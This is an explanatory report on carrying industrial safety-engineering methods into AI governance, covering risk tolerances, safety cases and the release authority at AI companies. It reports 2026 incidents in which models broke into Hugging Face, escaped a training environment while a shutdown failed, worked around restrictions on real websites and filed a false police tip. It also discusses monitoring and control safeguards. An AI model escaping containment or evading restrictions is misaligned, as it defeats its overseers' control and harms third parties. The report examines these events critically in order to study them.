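| Safety goal | A cooling failure bursts the vessel no more than once in 50,000 years | Plant manager, who accepts that rate |
| System requirement | The chlorine stops within 60 seconds of the vessel reaching its limit, and the shut-off fails at most 2 times in 1,000 | Safety engineer |
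| Software requirement | Close the valve if the reading stays above the limit for 5 seconds, or if the sensor stops reporting | Software lead, and a reviewer who didn't write it |
| Test | Engineers heat the sensor and time how long the chlorine takes to stop | Test engineer |
| Independent assessment | Someone outside the project checks every step and how they fit together | Assessor |

The plant records the links between these steps so that people can follow them in either direction, which engineers call traceability. For example, operators might complain that brief false readings keep stopping production, and a programmer might propose waiting 30 seconds instead of 5 before closing the valve. Without the link, the original 5 seconds would look arbitrary. With it, the programmer can find the 60-second limit and see that a 30-second wait, plus the 40 seconds the valve takes to close, would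 exceed it.

Engineers can follow the links downwards to see what else has to change. If the plant adopts a catalyst that leaves operators only two minutes, they can list every requirement, setting and test that was based on four. They can also find requirements that nobody has tested. Following the links upwards, they may find tests that serve no requirement, and the plant could start with these if it wants to reduce safety clutter.

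Traceability doesn't show whether the linked claims are true. The Nimrod safety case, for example, relied on fire protection that the aircraft didn't have. To test the claims themselves, the part of the standard on electronic systems (IEC, 2000) includes three kinds of check. In verification, engineers compare the result of each step with the step before. In validation, they confirm that the finished system meets its safety requirements. An independent assessor then judges whether all of this work is credible. The assessor must be more independent of the project when more is at stake. At the standard's lowest level, a colleague who didn't work on the project may be enough, but the highest level requires a separate organisation.

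### How reliable the shut-off must be

The limit of 2 failures in 1,000 comes from three other numbers. The plant manager will tolerate a burst vessel at a rate of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years. IEC 61508 doesn't supply this figure, so someone has to choose it. The plant has replaced its old pump, and the engineers expect the new one to fail 0.1 times a year. When it does, operators miss the alarm or respond too late one time in ten. The vessel bursts only if the pump, the alarm and the shut-off all fail:

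0.1 × 0.1 × (chance that the shut-off fails) ≤ 2×10⁻⁵

The shut-off may therefore fail at most 2×10⁻³ of the times that the plant needs it. Engineers put such figures into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). PR electronics, which makes instruments for industrial plants, lists them:

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
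| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts a safeguard as low demand if it has to act no more than once a year. The shut-off will probably have to act about once a century, so it needs to be SIL 2. The alarm reduces the risk only tenfold. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* gives "sub-SIL" as the usual term for safeguards that weak.

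The SIL 2 band allows a higher failure rate than the requirement does. A SIL 2 device could fail 8 times in 1,000, and the vessel would then burst four times as often as the plant manager agreed to. The engineers should therefore write down the required failure rate as well as the SIL.

They could also have the inputs wrong. The old pump failed twice in one year, and if the new one is no better, the shut-off must fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, which is the strict end of SIL 3. The multiplication also assumes that the alarm and the shut-off fail independently. If both use the same sensor, and it is broken in one pump failure out of 100, the vessel will burst about once in 1,000 years however good the valve and the software are, which is 50 times the tolerable rate.

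The number also leads to a testing procedure, because a stuck valve gives no sign of being stuck. If a hidden fault develops about once in 250 years and technicians test every year, a fault lasts six months on average before they find it. The shut-off is then out of action 0.2% of the time, which just meets the requirement. Testing every two years would double both that figure and the risk of a burst vessel. A manager who wants to save money by testing less often therefore needs approval from someone who can accept the extra risk.

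This arithmetic doesn't work for software. Valves wear out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 has a separate part for software, and The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a guide to assessing software against the standard. At higher levels, the standard calls for stricter methods of design, review and testing, on the assumption that they leave fewer mistakes. People therefore judge how carefully the software was written instead of calculating how often it will fail. That judgement is harder for AI, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line.

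Under ISO 26262, carmakers assign safety levels by rating how badly each hazard could hurt someone, how often people are in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. They don't use a tolerable accident rate. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets the worst rating on all three and needs the strictest of four levels, Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D. A minor hazard needs only ordinary quality management. Some version of this might suit AI better than the plant's method, because experts can often agree that one danger is more serious or harder to stop than another even when they can't agree on the probability of either.

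### From a mission to a release rule

For AI, Campos and colleagues propose pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often attackers get past a filter. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too. Once a company has set its risk tolerance and one of the thresholds, it can derive the other.

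In one fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

At the imaginary company, the whole chain might look like this:

| Link | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Build AI that benefits everyone | Values |
| Objective | A novice gets no more help from our model than from a web search | Values, and a choice of which harms to count |
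| Risk tolerance | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that our models enable a mass-casualty attack | Judgement about how much risk the public should bear |
| Capability threshold (risk indicator) | 20% on the weapons-related tasks, with safeguards off | Judgement that this score predicts real help |
| Required safeguard (control indicator) | 20% or less with safeguards on, while a team tries to break them | Judgement that real attackers won't do better than the team |
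| Procedure | The test lead runs the tasks, an independent reviewer signs, and the release waits for a pass | Mostly things an auditor can check |
| Record | The signed report, with date and model version | Fact |

The board would approve the tolerance, the head of safety would propose the thresholds with reasons, and the chief executive would sign the procedure. An auditor could check the last two rows fairly quickly. Whether the procedure protects anyone depends on the middle three rows, which rely most on expert opinion.

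ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, makes top management responsible for setting an AI policy and objectives that fit the organisation's strategy. The objectives must be consistent with the policy and, "if practicable", measurable. The organisation must monitor and update them and tell staff about them. For each objective, it must plan what to do, what resources to use, who is responsible, when to finish and how to evaluate the results. Designated managers must also approve the plan for treating risks and accept the remaining risk.

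OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this standard as one of several that inform OpenAI's approach. Under the standard, the imaginary company's objective would have an owner and a deadline. But the standard doesn't set a level of safety, so a company could satisfy these clauses with an objective that is easy to meet.

When the plant's arithmetic is applied to the AI company, the result depends heavily on the middle rows. Suppose two groups a year seriously attempt to build a biological weapon with the company's model, and that without safeguards the model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. To stay within the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards can fail against at most 5% of such groups. If the model would raise the chance by ten points, they can fail against at most 0.5%. If it would raise the chance by only 0.05 points, the company needs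 no safeguards. Well-informed people could make any of these estimates, though the highest is 200 times the lowest.

Attackers can also adapt to a safeguard, which a broken pump cannot do. If a filter blocks a request, the attacker can reword it and try again. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. A control indicator based on single requests would therefore make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

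To narrow the guesses, Campos and colleagues suggest breaking each danger into steps and asking a panel of experts about one step at a time. For example, the panel might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The answer would still be an opinion, but other experts could challenge it more easily than a general feeling about cyber risk.

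They also suggest treating the risk tolerance as a budget. A company that allows itself a total risk of 1 in 1,000 must divide it among biological weapons, hacking and everything else. This would help with the earlier problem of several owners each accepting a risk that is tolerable alone but not when added to the others.

### Safety cases

The company still has to explain why all these links together make a release safe enough. That is the purpose of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe its four parts:

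- The scope is the system and the conditions of use that the case covers. In their example, it includes a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.
- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. Their example treats a chance of 10⁻⁷ or more a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable.
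- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports the arguments, and includes test results, reports from outside testers and how the developer obtained them.

A developer usually writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. The reviewer and decision-maker assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

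A safety framework applies to all of a company's advanced models, while a safety case is about one system, but Buhl and colleagues want the case to justify the framework too. Besides reporting that a model had scored below 20%, the imaginary company would have to argue that a model with such a score is safe enough to release, which is the link that was missing at the start. It would also have to claim that it had considered every serious danger, and a good reviewer might then ask why nobody had tested for hacking.

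*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The imaginary company could argue that its first two models were unable to cause a catastrophe. The third scored 31%, so the company had to argue that its safeguards were strong enough, which is harder because it depends on what attackers will think of.

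Even in older industries, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics think they give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. To support the example objective's limit of 10⁻⁷ a year from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event, so the safety case has to depend almost entirely on its argument.

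### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

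According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must show that the developer has looked for flaws in the training data and scoring that might teach the model to cheat, that the model can't get out of its test environment, and that monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

A member of another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. This is better than an ordinary devil's advocate, whom colleagues can ignore. Next, senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal overseers such as the company's safety and security committee can see the documents, and auditors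 get enough access to check them.

The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability. The company therefore needs to be able to trace which runs relied on the claim that turned out to be false.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to change them. A veto also leaves each reviewer to decide how much risk is too much. Two reviewers who agree on every fact could still vote differently if one would accept a 1% chance of a serious escape and the other wouldn't.

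In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, Westover opposes using safety cases as the main way to decide when companies should halt. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to let development continue, and they would approve dangerous models. Checks at deployment may also come too late, since someone could steal the model or the methods behind it first.

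OpenAI's guidelines apply before and during training, which partly answers the objection about timing but not the one about judgement. Westover would prefer simple limits for now, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check that far more easily than a safety case, although choosing six months rather than three or twelve also takes judgement. Westover still wants companies to assess risks and to develop a proper science of risk assessment. A safety case can help with that even if nobody treats it as a permit, because it makes a company write down its weakest assumptions where others can challenge them.

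Frontier AI has no equivalent of IEC 61508 for reviewers to apply. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out plans to work with developers on technical best practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI's reason, given in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), is that rapid progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, especially now that dangers emerge during development.

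### Whether to put a number on tolerable risk

The plant manager signed for a harm and a rate. AI companies have mostly defined only the harm. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition doesn't include how likely such harm may be before the company has to stop. (SaferAI's scores, discussed in the previous section, also take into account whether a company sets a risk tolerance.)

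Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want companies to start setting limits on both the likelihood and severity of harm. They point out that any company that releases a model accepts some risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. If nobody has set a limit beforehand, managers can see the estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. A numerical limit also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers, and lets engineers replace a safeguard with a better one, which is harder under a rule that names the safeguard.

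The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. AI companies have no record of catastrophes to count, the technology has an enormous range of uses, and attackers adapt. Koessler and colleagues agree that the estimates are highly unreliable, and add that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

A company might tolerate a yearly risk of 0.5%, and four experts might estimate the risk from its new model at 0.02%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The model passes if the company uses the median, 0.3%, but fails if it uses the average, about 0.9%. If the company chooses between them after seeing the estimates, it can get whichever answer it wants without anyone lying. It should choose the method before seeing the estimates, let someone outside the product team pick the experts, and show decision-makers the full range of estimates.

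People also disagree about what the number should be. Setting it requires deciding how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. Campos and colleagues' example of a tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' example is a million times lower. Both are only illustrations, and the harms may not be equally severe, since damaging infrastructure may not kill anyone. Still, two aviation engineers would be unlikely to choose examples this far apart.

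Supporters can reply that a company that leaves out the number is still making a guess about risk. A company that sets its capability threshold at 20% has assumed that the risk at 19% is tolerable, and others could challenge that assumption more easily if the company had written it down. This is a good reason to state a number, though it gives less support for letting the number determine the decision.

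Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on capability, which they can measure better. Companies would also consider risk estimates when making decisions, and would give them more weight if the estimates improved. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures to require.

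British nuclear regulation offers another way to use rough estimates, by setting two limits. It treats the annual risk of death to a member of the public from each plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is of little use when it falls close to a single limit, but it may still show that a risk is clearly above the upper one.

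Using a numerical limit to inform the decision, without making it binding, looks like a sensible compromise for now. But an executive can then ignore the limit whenever it is inconvenient, so the company should record each time this happens and why. If the board sees four such cases in a year, it will know that there is a problem with either the limit or the executive.

### When the launch date conflicts with a requirement

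A company turns a product objective into more specific requirements, much as it does with a safety objective. "Launch by 1 June" becomes a date for finishing training, then a date for the tests, and finally the number of days that testers get. Everyone can tell whether the company has met the launch date, and people's bonuses may depend on it, so it usually takes priority over a vague objective such as "release responsibly".

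The product objective can also influence the safety analysis, as Boeing's promise to Southwest Airlines may have done with MCAS on the 737 MAX. This is worse than skipping a test, because if analysts play down a hazard, no one writes the requirement that would have delayed the launch.

At the imaginary company, the launch was in eight days and the second test needed three weeks. Who should decide depends on what the head of product is asking for:

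- Moving the date, dropping a feature or launching to fewer customers is a product decision, as long as the release still meets the safety requirement.
- If the head of product thinks the requirement is wrong, the head of safety should decide, using evidence about the danger. The launch date is irrelevant to whether 20% is the right limit.
- If the requirement is right but the company wants to launch anyway, someone has to accept a residual risk. Within the company's tolerance, that can be the accountable executive.
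- If the risk is above the tolerance, the imaginary company lets its chief executive accept it and inform the board's risk committee. This makes the tolerance a default that one person can override. Since the chief executive also answers for revenue, a stricter company would send the decision to the board.

To reduce the conflict, OpenAI's guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and the response to any incident. According to 卜, safety also counts in performance reviews. This gives a leader who wants the run finished a personal reason not to rush it, though probably a weaker one if the bonus for finishing is larger.

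OpenAI has already had to choose between safety and its schedule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. If OpenAI had worked out those requirements before training began, it could have scheduled the two weeks.

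## Who can approve or stop a model at AI companies, and how they have used that power

When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, it said "we" had decided on it and did not name a person or committee. However, the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all assign such decisions to particular people. The case for management approval depends on these rules working in practice, because the power to approve models protects people only if whoever holds it sometimes refuses.

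### Who decides on paper

The table compares the three companies' rules. The OpenAI column uses the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The other two columns draw mainly on *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), which summarises Anthropic's May 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework. Both companies have since revised these documents.

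| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Staff, with advice from outside experts | Staff, who write a safety case |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The AGI Safety Council |
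| Who can overrule them | The board, and a safety committee that can halt a release | The board, where a trust appoints most of the directors | Alphabet, as the owner |
| Who can change the rules | The chief executive, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the trust | No body named |

### OpenAI: the chief executive decides and a committee can halt

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. For each major model, the group reviews the test results and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and provides the resources for safeguards. This role is fairly similar to that of the accountable executive in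 aviation.

The group has little power of its own. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", and this at least prevents a slow committee from delaying an urgent halt. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who ignored its advice would probably have to explain this to the staff.

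Changes to the framework go through the same steps, so Altman can approve changes to the rules for his own decisions. OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. The company presents material changes to that document to directors "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days, but it doesn't promise to wait for the directors' consent.

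The strongest check on Altman comes from outside these documents, from the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the agreement with California's attorney general that came with this change. The foundation owns only 26% of the corporation but controls it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

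The framework already allowed the board to reverse a decision before the agreement. But OpenAI can rewrite its framework at any time, while the agreement was made with a law enforcement official. The agreement also addresses the problem of a weak standard in principle, because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals did, but told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings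 as a non-voting observer.

### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model that might have crossed one of its danger thresholds only if the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved. They had to notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but didn't need their agreement. Requiring the officer's approval makes the process safer only if the officer is willing to refuse. In October 2024, Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who co-founded the company with Amodei and others. Kaplan had the expertise and standing to disagree with Amodei, but he was not an outsider.

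The trust approves certain Risk Reports but otherwise acts through the board. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. If those three wanted to release a model and the four directors chosen by the trust didn't, the trust's side would win by one vote, but one trust appointee changing sides would reverse the result. The trustees could then replace that director, but perhaps not before the release.

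Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees. Several parties must agree to any change in the structure, which protects it from a hasty decision by shareholders. The trust can decide who sits on the board, but Frazier has seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model, so the board may have to insist on being consulted.

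### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave the decision to a group, the AGI Safety Council, instead of an executive. The company could make a model with dangerous capabilities generally available only after the council had approved a safety case. Google DeepMind has since removed the names of its councils from the framework, so outsiders no longer know whose approval the company needs.

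Google DeepMind's commitment to stop was also loose. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, the company "might" pause deployment or development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It added that its use of the framework could depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

At Meta and xAI, a formal structure would matter less because one person has so much control over each company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who blocked a model against his wishes could soon lose their seats. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Both companies signed the White House accord, but it doesn't give their new board committees the power to stop a model.

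### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this, but four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

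More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The board's legal power over the chief executive depended in practice on employees staying, and the directors had not prepared them for the decision to fire Altman or given them much evidence for it.

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted Sam Altman's dismissal. People often describe the episode instead as a safety board losing to commercial interests. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the review, by the law firm WilmerHale, also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry.

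The directors had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of those who voted to remove Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the review had found that concerns about product safety were not behind the board's decision. Both statements can be true, because the board couldn't oversee a launch it learned about from social media, even if it later dismissed Altman for other reasons.

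The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how a safety veto would work, but it shows why the power to halt one model is more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Directors who think a release needs another month can ask for it, and few employees would resign over that. The 2025 agreement gives the Safety and Security Committee the narrower power to halt a model.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

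Four months before the crisis, OpenAI and six other companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report on safety. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what the 16 companies had done to meet them.

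The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 480 combinations of company and question, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. A company scored 1 if the evidence was sufficient and 0 if not.

| Result | Score |
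|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 54% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the commitment may not have suited them. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had less time than the others.

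The high scores also call for caution, because a company could earn a point by publishing a document about something it would have done anyway. None of the 30 questions was about who approves a release or whether that person had ever refused one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of compliance, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months.

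These scores are two years out of date, and they measured what companies published more than what they did. The events of 2026 are better evidence of whether the people in charge will stop work that is going badly.

### The halts of 2026

| Date | Company | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools to reach the internet | OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face |
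| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until further notice | Monitoring, alignment and security had to keep ahead of the risks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | A model had got out of a restricted training environment |
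| 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and filters against misuse needed improvement |

These halts cost money and time, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

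Executives or the companies themselves announced all of these halts. A board or committee may have pushed for some of them in private, but OpenAI didn't credit one in its August statements. The halts therefore show that managers will sometimes use their own power to stop, but not that anyone else can make them stop.

### Astra and the rule about halting

Astra is the best test so far of a written rule, because OpenAI had decided in April 2025 what it would do if a model reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework then requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

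OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, it was still planning the update to the framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

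OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule. It had specified stricter controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights, and it stopped whatever didn't meet them. It also strengthened the protections against harmful hacking before the release. A critic can reply that a company writing a new standard while a model is waiting to be released will tend to write one that the model can meet. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to accept the safeguards as good enough, and Altman, who also has to think about revenue, then decides.

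The August pause doesn't seem to have delayed Astra much either. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Yicai also quotes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run going badly. They had no evidence of this, but they were right that outsiders would struggle to tell a safety pause from a failing run.

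Under the agreement with California, the Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release, but it did not. Perhaps its members examined the safeguards closely and were satisfied. If the committee published its reasons, with sensitive details removed, people outside OpenAI could judge that for themselves.

### The September escape

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed several incidents in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

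The incident that led to the pause happened five days earlier, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

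Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If this alert was in that category, the manual stop came about two hours late. Everyone involved had the authority they needed and received an alert in good time, but they had neither a shutdown that worked nor a habit of checking whether it had.

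OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and to start a new run with better alignment methods. Abandoning a run costs more than pausing one, so the decision suggests that the company took the failure seriously.

### Anthropic's incidents and its delay

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude took these actions during tests and everyday work inside the company, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

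In July, a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic could have cut off internet access in July if someone had told its managers what was happening.

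The delay Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was different because no incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller experiments continued. The company also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

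Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy. The company has now delayed a model less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when new investors might have preferred good news about growth. This counts in favour of giving companies discretion, because an executive who was free to decide chose to be careful.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei began the delay at his own discretion and could end it the same way. Anthropic might reply that the delay is meant to allow time for work on security and alignment, so it shouldn't be judged by how many days it postpones those capabilities. An outside auditor could usefully check in January whether six weeks of that work makes the next model noticeably safer.

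### What overseers need besides authority

A committee can stop only what it knows about, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he said, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some models that could use tools.

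The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Only senior managers could divert that much computing power to monitoring.

Overseers also rely on employees willing to inform them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In October, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed wrote an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. One had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and another had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety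 cases.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. The three say they acted within the company's normal practices, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. They are one side in a dispute about their own jobs, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But whoever is right, the committee will hear less if staff believe they could be fired for speaking to outsiders, and its members may not notice.

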